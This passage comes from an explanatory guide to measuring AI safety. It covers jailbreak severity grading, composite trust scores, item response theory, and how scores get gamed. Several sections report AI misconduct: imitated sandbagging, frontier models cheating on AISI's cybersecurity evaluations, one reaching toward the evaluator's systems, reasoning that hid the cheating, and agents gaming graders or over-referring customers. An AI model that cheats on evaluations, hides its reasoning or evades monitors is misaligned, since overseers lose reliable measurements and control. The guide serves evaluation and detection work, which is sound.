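| AIVSS, weak or no safeguards | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| AIVSS, partial safeguards | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| AIVSS, strong safeguards | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

An assessor who changes the safeguard rating from weak to partial removes every critical finding, because even the maximum score of 10 is multiplied by 0.83 and falls to 8.3, below the critical threshold. OWASP tells assessors to assume weak safeguards unless they can demonstrate better ones. Assessors should publish the evidence for their rating because it can change the count so much.

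Events outside the system can also change a grade. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would get level 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. Grading this way makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it would make an unrepaired model appear to improve over time. To compare versions, the same people should grade old and new findings together, on one scale and as of one date, without knowing which version each came from.

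It matters who grades the findings. The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning of the Amazon report, while Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers grade jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished rules, and have a commercial reason to grade them low. Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks to developers and Gleave runs an organisation that tests their models, so they have a stake too. They propose a published scale with appeals to an independent expert, which would reduce the influence of either side.

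A wider scope tends to raise the count. If the shop's agent has become able to cancel orders since the first exercise, the second red team has more to attack. Findings that involve the cancellation tool are real, new weaknesses, but the shop should report them separately from findings in the original scope.

Attackers also improve between tests, since the second team may have better tools or may have read the first team's report. Suppose the first team found 4 critical weaknesses in the old version, and a stronger team finds 6 in the new one. If the stronger team then spends the same time on the old version and finds 9, the increase from 4 to 6 reflects the change in teams rather than a regression. Testing the old version again costs money, but no adjustment to the original count can replace it.

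### Estimating what nobody found

Even a complete retest record covers only known weaknesses. Capture–recapture, a method that ecologists use to count fish, offers a rough estimate of the rest. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second sample and see how many carry marks. With two red teams in place of two catches,

estimated total = (findings by team A × findings by team B) / (findings by both).

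If team A finds 12 weaknesses, team B finds 10, and 6 appear in both reports, the estimated total is 20. The teams have found 16 different weaknesses, which leaves about 4 undiscovered. With only 3 in common, the estimated total would be 40, and about 21 would remain undiscovered. Small overlaps therefore make the estimate very uncertain.

The method assumes that the teams work independently on the same version, that they can tell when two findings are the same, and that every weakness is about equally easy to find. The last assumption fails badly for AI systems. If a version has 10 easy weaknesses that each team has a 90% chance of finding, and 30 hard ones that each team has a 10% chance of finding, then on average each team finds 12 and they share 8.4. The estimated total is therefore about 17, while the true total is 40. The teams would conclude that they had missed one or two weaknesses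 when they had missed about 24.

The estimate will also be too low if the teams learned the same tricks from the same sources, because their findings will overlap too much. If they divide the work between them, their findings will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high. The exercises before and after a repair can't serve as the two samples, because the repair removes some of the shared findings. People can phrase an attack on a language model in endless ways, so the "total number of weaknesses" also depends on how the team merges duplicates. The estimate is most useful as a warning. If two capable teams search the same scope and find mostly different things, a third would probably find more.

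### What counts are good for

Despite these problems, a count of open critical findings is easy to understand and leads directly to repairs. Each finding comes with steps that an engineer can quickly reproduce, whereas an engineer can't tell from a 1.2-point difference in a failure rate where to start. The severity grades are inexact, but they help engineers decide what to fix first. In FAU's study, three quarters of users considered CVSS useful, although almost half thought its scores were inconsistent.

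OWASP recommends using the bands for this purpose and ignoring small differences within them, so that a 9.4 and a 9.7 have equal priority. It also warns against averaging scores across findings, because equal steps on the scale don't represent equal amounts of harm. A composite score that weights findings by band, such as ten points for each critical finding and five for each high one, has the same defect.

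Published counts would also help outsiders. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to publish how many jailbreaks people have reported for each model, how severe they were and how long the developer took to fix them. Repair times would be especially informative, because they depend less on how hard anyone searched. The counts would need to be published with the amount of search effort, because otherwise a developer that invited a hundred testers would look worse than one that invited none.

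The shop could record the essentials in a short entry: "Four testers spent 50 hours on version 3, covering the original scope plus order cancellation, and scored findings with CVSS v4.0. Of four old critical findings, one is fixed, one is partly fixed, one is still present and one has returned. There is one new critical finding, which can also be reproduced on version 1."

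## What can a composite safety or trust score hide?

A composite safety or trust score combines several measures into one number, which can rise while one of those measures gets much worse. The number also depends partly on choices that have nothing to do with the system. Many model rankings, safety grades and "trust scores" are composites. The shop now has failure rates, a list of negative flips, separate results for each language and a retest record for its findings, and a manager who has to approve the release may reasonably ask for a single score instead.

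### How to build one

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide for people who rank countries, sets out ten steps. Three of them largely determine the result: choosing the measures, rescaling them, and weighting and combining them.

Rescaling is necessary because nobody can sensibly add a failure rate to a count of findings. One common method, min–max, sets the worst system in the comparison to 0 and the best to 100:

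rescaled score = 100 × (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

Other methods rank the systems, measure each one's distance from a reference system, or sort the scores into grades.

Suppose the shop chooses four measures for its agent. One is resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a delivery note. All four are percentages on which higher is better, so the team can skip the rescaling. It gives them equal weights and tries three ways of combining them. The arithmetic mean adds the four scores and divides by four. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the fourth root:

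geometric mean = (x₁ × x₂ × x₃ × x₄)^(1/4).

The third way is to take the lowest of the four.

| Measure | Baseline | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | 90 | 95 | +5 |
| Resistance to prompt injection | 90 | 60 | −30 |
| Truthfulness | 70 | 90 | +20 |
| Answering of harmless requests | 70 | 95 | +25 |
| **Arithmetic mean** | 80 | 85 | +5 |
| **Geometric mean** | 79.4 | 83.6 | +4.2 |
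| **Minimum** | 70 | 60 | −10 |

Hidden instructions now succeed 40% of the time, up from 10%, yet both the arithmetic and geometric means of the four scores have risen. A surplus on one measure has made up for a deficit on another, which the OECD calls compensability. To reduce it, the OECD suggests the geometric mean, which gives low scores more influence. The choice makes little difference here. With the other three scores at their current values, the arithmetic mean would fall below the baseline's only if resistance to injection dropped below 40, and the geometric mean only if it dropped below 49.

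Only the minimum falls, but it ignores every measure except the worst. If a different update moved all four scores to 71, the minimum would rise by a point even though refusal and resistance to injection had each lost 19 points. The minimum also tends to fall as the team adds measures. If ten measures all have a true value of 90 and a standard error of 2, the lowest result will be about 87 on average, by chance alone.

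### Changing the score without changing the system

The OECD describes all weights as value judgements. That includes equal weights, which look neutral but treat one point of truthfulness as worth one point of resistance to injection. The OECD gives gross domestic product as an example of a composite with a solid basis, since it can add cars to haircuts using their prices. Leaks and refusals have no prices, so someone has to choose their weights. If the shop gives resistance to injection 40% of the weight and the other measures 20% each, the composite falls from 82 to 80. The new version scores higher than the old one if injection has less than about 36% of the weight, and lower if it has more.

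Weights can also change unintentionally. Suppose the shop groups refusal and resistance to injection under "security", averages them, and then averages security with the other two measures. Injection now has a sixth of the weight instead of a quarter, and the composite rises from 76.7 to 87.5. The grouping alone has more than doubled the apparent gain.

Rescaling against rivals makes the score depend on the other systems in the comparison. In the first row below, the rivals' scores run from 40 to 100 on every measure. The second row leaves out the rivals with the best and worst resistance to injection, so the shop's own two versions, at 90 and 60, have the highest and lowest scores on that measure.

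| Range of scores on injection | Baseline, after min–max | New version, after min–max |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 100 | 66.7 | 75.0 |
| 60 to 90 | 70.8 | 66.7 |

The update now looks like a regression instead of an improvement, although neither version has changed. The narrower range increases the gap between them on injection from 50 rescaled points to 100. The OECD warns that min–max rescaling can magnify small differences in this way.

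Revising a component test causes a similar problem. Suppose the shop replaces its refusal test with a harder one, on which the new version scores 75 instead of 95. The new version's composite drops from 85 to 80, the same as the baseline's composite with the old test, so the update seems to have achieved nothing. If the team reruns the baseline on the harder test and it scores 68, the baseline's composite falls to 74.5, which is the proper figure to compare with the new version's 80.

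Some composite scores include measures that can change even if the system doesn't. The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Overview* (2025) describes a report card that scores AI models daily on transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. A buyer may well care about a supplier's reputation, but if the overall score fell overnight, an engineer would have to check the six component scores before concluding that the model had got worse.

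### Do safety benchmarks measure one thing?

An average makes most sense when its parts measure the same underlying quality. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether safety benchmarks measure the same quality. They collected answers from up to 192 chat models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items, taking one answer per item at temperature zero. They then removed unanswered items and items on which all models had the same result, which left 5,067.

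Item response theory comes from the design of school and aptitude tests. It estimates how hard each question is and how able each test-taker is at the same time. For model m and item j,

P(rewarded answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_j(θ_m − b_j))).

Here θ_m is the model's ability and b_j is the item's difficulty. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of giving the answer the benchmark rewards. The discrimination, a_j, sets how sharply that chance changes with ability. If a model's ability is one unit above an item's difficulty, its chance is 88% when a_j is 2 and 62% when a_j is 0.5. On a refusal benchmark, "ability" is just the tendency to refuse.

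Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted this equation to each benchmark separately, which gave every model eight ability estimates. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with a valid score on every item, looking for a few hidden traits that could explain why scores rise and fall together. One trait explained only 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. Two traits reached 0.88 on a standard index of fit, where the usual threshold is 0.95, and three reached 0.97.

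| Benchmarks | What they reward | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Contextual harm |
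| Health-ORSC | Handling health requests whose harm depends on context | Contextual harm |

Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89, so the two benchmarks rank models in nearly the same order. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard were between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Truthfulness was almost uncorrelated with strictness (0.01).

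The evidence against a single trait is strong, but it is less certain that there are three. A separate analysis of individual items favoured two factors by one criterion, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regard "at least two" as the firm conclusion. The third factor may partly reflect how replies were graded, since AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks that score replies by matching strings of text. It is also odd that Do-Not-Answer, a refusal benchmark, is grouped with truthfulness. The factor names are the researchers' own labels.

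### Counting twice and cancelling out

Five of the eight benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, and only one, OR-Bench-Hard, mainly rewards answering harmless ones. Suppose an update makes a model more reluctant in general, and it gains 10 points on each of the five and loses 10 on OR-Bench-Hard. The plain average of the eight rises by five points, because it counts much the same behaviour five times and the added refusals of harmless requests only once.

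A composite of only HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard has the opposite fault. The gain of 10 and the loss of 10 cancel, so the average stays the same however strict the model becomes. A team that relied on this average would miss a large change in how its system treats customers.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show how much information such cancelling destroys. They averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard and tested how well 25 well-chosen items could reproduce the resulting ranking of models. The correlation with the full ranking was 0.79, and it rose to 0.96 when they reversed the over-refusal score so that all three benchmarks rewarded strictness. The reversed composite is a clearer measurement but a poor safety score, because it rewards a model for refusing harmless requests. Reporting refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately avoids both problems.

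The negative correlation describes the models that developers have built so far, but a particular update can still improve both measures. In *CredLeakBench*, for example, the list of trusted destinations reduced GPT-5.6-luna's leaks and helped it complete more legitimate tasks. Two separate scores would show both improvements, but a single combined score could rise by the same amount if one measure improved a lot and the other got slightly worse.

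The OECD cautions against deciding by correlation alone which measures to drop. In its example, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website correlated at 0.88, yet someone building a composite score could still argue that they measure different things. A shop might likewise want to keep two refusal tests with similar results if one covers fraud and the other covers threats to staff.

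An average of percentages also makes differences near the top of the scale look small. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applies the same equation to six safety benchmarks. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. A model that scores 95.7% fails 43 times as often as one that scores 99.9%, but in a composite of four equally weighted measures, that gap changes the score by about one point.

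### Checking the pattern of answers

Averaging scores into a composite also discards the pattern of answers, which can show that a test has gone wrong. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this pattern to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately changes its performance during an evaluation. They imitated sandbagging with a system prompt that told models they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. Depending on the trial, the instruction applied to every HarmBench item, only to the model's weakest category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared.

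The first check compares a model's answers with those the equation predicts. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones is suspicious even if its total score is ordinary. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of genuine models, the check caught 90% of the runs that targeted one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout, because such a model looks like any other strict model. A second check, which compares the model's ability on 40 items with its earlier result, caught 84% of these cautious runs. Together, the two checks caught 94–97% of each kind of run.

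The same data can show whether a provider has swapped one model for another. A 40-item test could distinguish 99.5% of the 8,911 pairs of models on at least one benchmark. The other 41 pairs had nearly equal abilities, but half of them differed on more than 1,000 items. In a trial with 16 models behind APIs, matching 500 answers to stored ones identified 13 of 14 distinct models. The method did not separate two catalogue entries that were probably the same model under different names.

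One of the 16 gave different results from two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude that its behaviour had changed, since they expected only 2.0% from random variation. But they also report that a typical model's results differed on 25% of TruthfulQA items in repeated tests, so the evidence of a change is weaker than the comparison with 2.0% suggests. The sandbagging models were following an instruction, and a model that had learned during training to conceal its behaviour would probably be harder to catch. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a blog post by the same researchers, applies the 94–97% rates to swapped models too, but the paper gives them only for sandbagging.

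The equation also makes tests cheaper, because it shows which items tell the team most about a model of a given ability:

information = a_j² × P × (1 − P).

The best items separate stronger models from weaker ones sharply, and the model being tested has about a 50% chance of passing them. A test of about ten such items, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, estimated scores on three of the eight benchmarks with 18–34% less error than ten random items. With 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight. A team could run this short test after every small change and save the full set for releases, though it would have to recalibrate the items as models change.

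### Grades relative to a reference

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, reports a grade. Its score is the percentage of a system's replies that break the benchmark's rules. *AILuminate* (2025) explains that most grades depend on the ratio

S* = system's violation rate / reference system's violation rate.

The last two columns below work out the bands for two possible reference systems.

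| Grade | Rule | Reference at 4% | Reference at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Violation rate of 0.1% or less | 0.1% or less | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | S* of 0.5 or less | Up to 2% | Up to 1% |
| Good | S* between 0.5 and 1.5 | 2–6% | 1–3% |
| Fair | S* from 1.5 to below 3 | 6–12% | 3–6% |
| Poor | S* of 3 or more | 12% or more | 6% or more |

A system that breaks the rules in 4% of replies is Good against one reference and Fair against a stricter one. MLCommons built its original reference from the two safest "accessible" systems, which were open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (weights). As small open models become safer, the reference can get stricter and an unchanged system can drop a grade. The pool of accessible models can also change. The consortium's newer jailbreak benchmark, described in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues,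 2026), counts models of up to 31 billion parameters as accessible.

The bands are also wide. If the reference violation rate is 4%, a model's rate could nearly triple from one version to the next, from 2.1% to 5.9%, and its grade would still be Good. If twelve hazards had equal numbers of prompts, the violation rate for one of them could rise from 2% to 14% while the overall rate rose by only one percentage point. MLCommons publishes a grade for each hazard, which makes such a change easier to see.

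AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) lists the relative grading among the benchmark's acknowledged limitations. This grading makes sense for a buyer comparing a chatbot with others available, but a team comparing two versions of its own system should use the violation rates.

AILuminate's ordinary safety test doesn't measure resistance to jailbreaks, which the newer benchmark reports separately as a "resilience gap":

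resilience gap = safe replies to ordinary prompts (%) − safe replies to the same prompts under attack (%).

Across eight open-weight models, the average rate of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 points. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, which implies that it averaged roughly zero for the five larger ones. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack. Maple and colleagues don't know whether these models are robust, failed to understand the disguised requests, or refused because the prompts looked like jailbreaks. They also found that their grader models tended to mark safe replies as unsafe.

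The gap between a system's rates of unsafe replies with and without an attack can mislead by itself. A system that gives unsafe replies 30% of the time in both conditions has a gap of zero, while one that goes from 1% to 5% under attack has a gap of four percentage points, though it is safer in both conditions. Maple and colleagues therefore treat ordinary safety and resilience as separate properties. They also advise reading both alongside a capability score, because a system that does nothing is trivially safe.

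### Plain averages and summary scores

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, ranks models by a Risk Index on which lower is safer. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, from late 2025, describes the index as the average of six tests of answering dangerous biology questions, resisting jailbreaks, overconfidence on exam questions, lying under pressure, strategic deception in text-based scenarios, and deliberate harm in text adventure games. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first at the time, with a score of 33.6. The Center runs every test itself, so the scores are more comparable than figures from different developers.

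With equal weights, a 12-point reduction in overconfidence on exam questions would cancel a 12-point increase in help with dangerous biology, though few people would consider the two changes equally important. The list also has no test for over-refusal, so a model that declined every request would do very well on the biology and jailbreak tests.

Composite scores can feed into other composite scores. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) grades companies, and the safety-performance part of the grade draws on the Center's benchmarks and two collections, HELM Safety and TrustLLM. Spagliardi and colleagues describe both collections as combining subsets of existing safety benchmarks. A single refusal test could therefore count more than once toward a company's grade, with a total weight that nobody chose.

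The system cards that Anthropic publishes with new models include a summary score for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intends. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third party's notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the method. One model puts the tested model through 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 written scenarios, and a judge model scores the tested model's behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions.

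The same average score can describe very different models. Suppose 2,300 sessions average 1.4 on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 10 (worst). If 920 sessions scored 2 and the rest scored 1, that would suggest a model with frequent minor faults. If about 100 scored 10 and the rest scored 1, that would suggest a model that occasionally does something terrible. The team needs the distribution of scores and the transcripts of the worst sessions to know which model it has.

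Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 calls it the company's "most aligned model to date" on this audit. The same card reports that the model invents factual claims slightly more often than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and states some answers confidently when it is unsure. Monitoring of internal use also caught attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of replies. These findings are compatible because they come from different tests, but a reader who saw only the "most aligned" claim would not learn that honesty had got worse in one respect.

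Even a perfect score depends on which items the testers chose. According to *Section 4a*, another part of the third-party notes, Mythos Preview scored 10.0 out of 10 for safety in a test of its behaviour as a coding agent. But it cheated in 37.5% of cases on coding problems with no legitimate solution, and in 20.0% when instructed not to. Both rates were lower than Opus 4.6's, so the new model was an improvement.

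### Why combine measures at all?

The OECD's case for composite scores is mainly practical. One number is easier to interpret than dozens of separate trends, and it helps people follow progress over time. It also attracts attention from journalists and decision-makers, which makes poor performers easier to hold to account. A manager with 50 measures will combine them somehow, perhaps by remembering only the most striking, and an explicit formula at least lets others object to how they were combined.

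Opponents of composite scores accept the individual measures but object to combining them, because they consider the weights arbitrary. The OECD doesn't try to settle the dispute. It regards a composite as a way to start a discussion, and a defensible one if the whole process is transparent. A team can use a composite to decide where to look first, but it is a poor test of whether to release a new version.

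The easiest remedy is to publish the components. A reader who sees the shop's four scores will notice the fall in resistance to injection and can weight the scores differently. This works less well with 50 components, because a few will change by chance alone. Each component therefore needs its own margin of error.

**A floor for each measure** prevents gains elsewhere from offsetting a serious loss. If the shop requires at least 85 on resistance to injection, the new version fails with 60, whatever its average. But a measure can still get worse without falling below its floor. A drop from 90 to 86 would pass, although successful injections had risen from 10% to 14%. The team should therefore also limit how far each measure may fall from the baseline, using the non-inferiority margins it set for individual tests. Floors are also sensitive to noise. With 200 injection attempts, a version whose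 true score is 86 would score below 85 about 30% of the time.

**Testing the weights** shows whether the ranking of two versions depends on a debatable choice. The shop can draw thousands of random sets of weights and recalculate both composites each time. If every way of dividing 100% among the four measures is equally likely, the new version scores higher in about 72% of draws. Many of the random weightings are absurd, so the 72% isn't the probability that the new version is safer. It shows only that a reasonable person could prefer either version, so the team has to argue about injection directly. If the new version were better on all four measures, it would win with any weights and the team wouldn't need that argument. The OECD recommends varying the choice of measures, the rescaling and the method of combination in the same way.

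**A frozen formula** keeps scores comparable over time. The team fixes the items, graders, weights and rescaling limits, and gives the formula a version number. With min–max rescaling, it would fix the ends of the scale at, say, 0 and 100 instead of taking them from the systems being compared. MLCommons requires anyone who quotes an AILuminate grade to state the language, the benchmark's full name and version, the system and the date of retrieval. Readers can then at least tell when two grades came from different editions.

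A frozen formula goes out of date, though. Models' scores bunch near the top of old tests, new kinds of attack go unmeasured, and developers can tune their models to the formula. When the shop revises its formula, it should score both versions under the old and new formulas, as it does when it replaces a grader. If the baseline is no longer available, it should start a new series of scores instead of continuing the old one.

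## How can a score rise without the system getting safer?

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Suppose the shop's manager promises the engineers a bonus if the agent's resistance to prompt injection rises from 60% to 85%. They may make the agent more resistant, but they could also raise the score by fixing only the cases in the test, trying many versions and reporting the one that got luckiest, or making the agent worse in some way that nobody measures. The agent might also find a way to exploit the scoring.

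Companies use benchmark results to market their AI models, and the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks in several provisions, so developers have strong incentives to raise their scores. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a 2025 review by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues of about 110 studies, lists gaming and misaligned incentives among the recurring problems with benchmarks.

### Repairing to the test

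Suppose the injection test has 200 items, and the agent resists 120 of them. While working on the repair, the engineers read 40 items, including 16 that the agent fails. They add a filter that recognises the wording of those 16. The score rises from 60% to 68%, but the agent still resists only 60% of attacks that the engineers haven't seen. This can happen unintentionally, because engineers naturally fix the failures they see.

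Training on material that resembles a test can have a similar effect. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They trained a model on data containing 0%, 30% or 70% Arena conversations. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%, but its performance on other tasks improved little.

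The website's operators object that ArenaHard has only 500 items and uses a language model as judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much scores from human voters would rise. That objection is fair, but the experiment still shows that a developer can double a test score with little improvement elsewhere.

A very large effect from a small edit is suspicious. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that safety instructions in prompts reduced unsafe behaviour by only 5–10% across four benchmarks. Larger effects do occur, as *CredLeakBench* found with its list of trusted destinations, but if the shop's one new sentence removes nearly every failure, the team should try fresh variants before believing the result.

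### Reporting the luckiest of many versions

Suppose the engineers write ten wordings of their sentence, and none of them changes the agent's true failure rate of 4.0%. They test each wording on a different set of 1,000 items, which gives each result a standard error of 0.62 percentage points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the lowest of the ten measured failure rates will, by chance, be on average 1.54 standard errors below the true rate.

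| Equally good versions tested | Average luck of the best, in standard errors | Apparent failure rate of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.7% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.0% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 2.8% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.6% |

The bias is smaller if every wording faces the same items, because an easy set then helps them all equally. If r is the correlation between their results,

average luck of the best of ten = 1.54 × standard error × √(1 − r).

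If r is 0.58, as in the shop's earlier comparison, the best wording still looks about 0.6 points better than it is. That is half the 1.2-point improvement the shop hoped to confirm.

Singh and colleagues found that companies were selecting versions in this way on Chatbot Arena. The site converts votes into scores on a scale where

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400)),

so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of comparisons. Singh and colleagues analysed about two million comparisons and found that some companies tested several anonymous variants and published a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 variants in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google tested ten between January and March.

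To measure the possible gain, they submitted two identical copies of a model from Cohere, which employed most of them and competes on the site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different candidate versions of another Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap is ordinary noise. This is right, but a company that publishes only its best score benefits from that noise. The margins of about 21 points imply a standard error of about 11, if they are 95% intervals. The highest score among 27 equally good variants, each tested that briefly, would then be about 21 points too high on average.

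The two sides disagree about the size of the bias. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives the gain in its simulation as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena calculates a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators argue that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants differed. They distinguish choosing a lucky variant from choosing a truly better one, which they consider the purpose of a benchmark. The distinction is sound, and more votes do reduce the gain due to luck. But a variant that truly wins more votes is better at pleasing voters, which doesn't make it safer.

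LMArena also denies favouring large companies, and points to a policy published in March 2024 that lets any developer submit variants. After the criticism, it promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model received 2,000 fresh votes. Under the April 2026 policy in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena marks the score of any model tested anonymously before release as preliminary until the model has enough fresh votes. It also now publishes a list of retired models.

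They have not adopted the recommendation to publish every variant's score permanently. Companies can still test several variants and receive the results privately. New votes correct the winner's score, but readers can't see how many variants the winner beat.

### Giving up what nobody measures

An agent that refuses every request will never leak an address. A less obvious way to prevent leaks is for the shop to tell its agent to pass every question about an account to staff. Leaks would fall to zero, but customers would wait hours for an answer. A test for over-refusal might not count these referrals as refusals, because the agent politely directs the customer to someone who can help.

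Many safety tests would let a system raise its score by becoming less useful. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, 24 of 40 benchmarks of agents' behaviour measure only safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that 11 of 22 models refused every request in a jailbreak test. A perfect score on that test doesn't show whether a model recognises harmful requests or has become reluctant in general, and the test can't measure any further improvement.

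### Agents that exploit the scoring

Suppose the shop's grader counts a refund as successful if the order's status is "refunded". An agent that changes the status without sending the customer any money will pass.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described how often models cheat in its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is out of scope or against the rules. In these tests, a model has to find a hidden string by breaking into a simulated system. An automated monitor looked for attempts to find the string by other means, such as searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the task.

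All five models tried to cheat without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts, with 475 runs per model.

| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The differences between the three GPT versions could be due to chance. The fall from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is about 1.3 standard errors, even assuming every run is independent, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI reduced cheating. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is about three standard errors and is probably real. All the rates count attempts rather than successes, and they are lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability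 results, and it knows of no successful cheating in those results.

Asking the models about their cheating was unreliable, because they described it as wrong less than half the time and sometimes called it permitted. Their written reasoning was little better. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases. In one task that a set-up error had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. It did no damage, but AISI thinks the attempt could have worked against less secure systems.

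NIST defines cheating more broadly than AISI does. When judging whether a test is valid, it counts any solution that violates the evaluator's intent as cheating, even if the instructions never ruled it out. An agent that finds an answer online has not demonstrated the skill the test is meant to measure, whether or not it knew that searching was forbidden. NIST cites a test by Scale AI in which blocking a website that hosts many benchmarks lowered models' performance by about 15%.

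Cheating also distorts comparisons between versions. Suppose a baseline solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, while the new version solves 48 honestly and gets credit for six more by cheating. The score rises from 50 to 54, although the new version is less capable and less trustworthy. A developer that trained its model to follow the rules more closely would be at a disadvantage on this measure.

It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. AISI found no clear trend and suspects that training methods matter more than capability. NIST cites an experiment in which more capable models generally cheated more on deliberately impossible tasks. The results may differ because a model can pass an impossible task only by cheating.

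### Does a safety score just measure capability?

A safety score can also rise because a model has become more capable in general. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safetywashing* that developers can then present this general progress as progress in safety. They scored the capability of 26 chat models using the weighted combination of 12 standard tests that best captured the differences between the models. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the capability ranking. In the table, 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. A higher benchmark score always means safer behaviour.

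| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding biased guesses | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm in text adventure games | −0.50 |
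| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so the first three tests look much like capability tests. The last two suggest that more capable models behaved worse in some respects. Ren and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably predict from a test's description whether it tracks capability, and recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark measure its correlation with capability.

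An improvement can be real even when the score correlates highly with capability. If a more knowledgeable model repeats fewer misconceptions, its users receive fewer false answers. The charge of safetywashing applies to claims that safety work produced the gain, or that other kinds of behaviour must have improved too. A developer could answer the charge by showing that its new model scores better than other models of the same capability.

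Later results weaken the link for some kinds of behaviour. *Safety, or Just Capability?* found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and its measure of misalignment in 21 models, but this shrank to −0.16 when the study expanded to 40, which is compatible with no relationship. Among models from the same company, correlations averaged close to zero for misalignment (−0.14) and were weak for resistance to jailbreaks (0.26). These results don't overturn the 2024 findings on TruthfulQA or ETHICS, which test what a model knows more than how it behaves.

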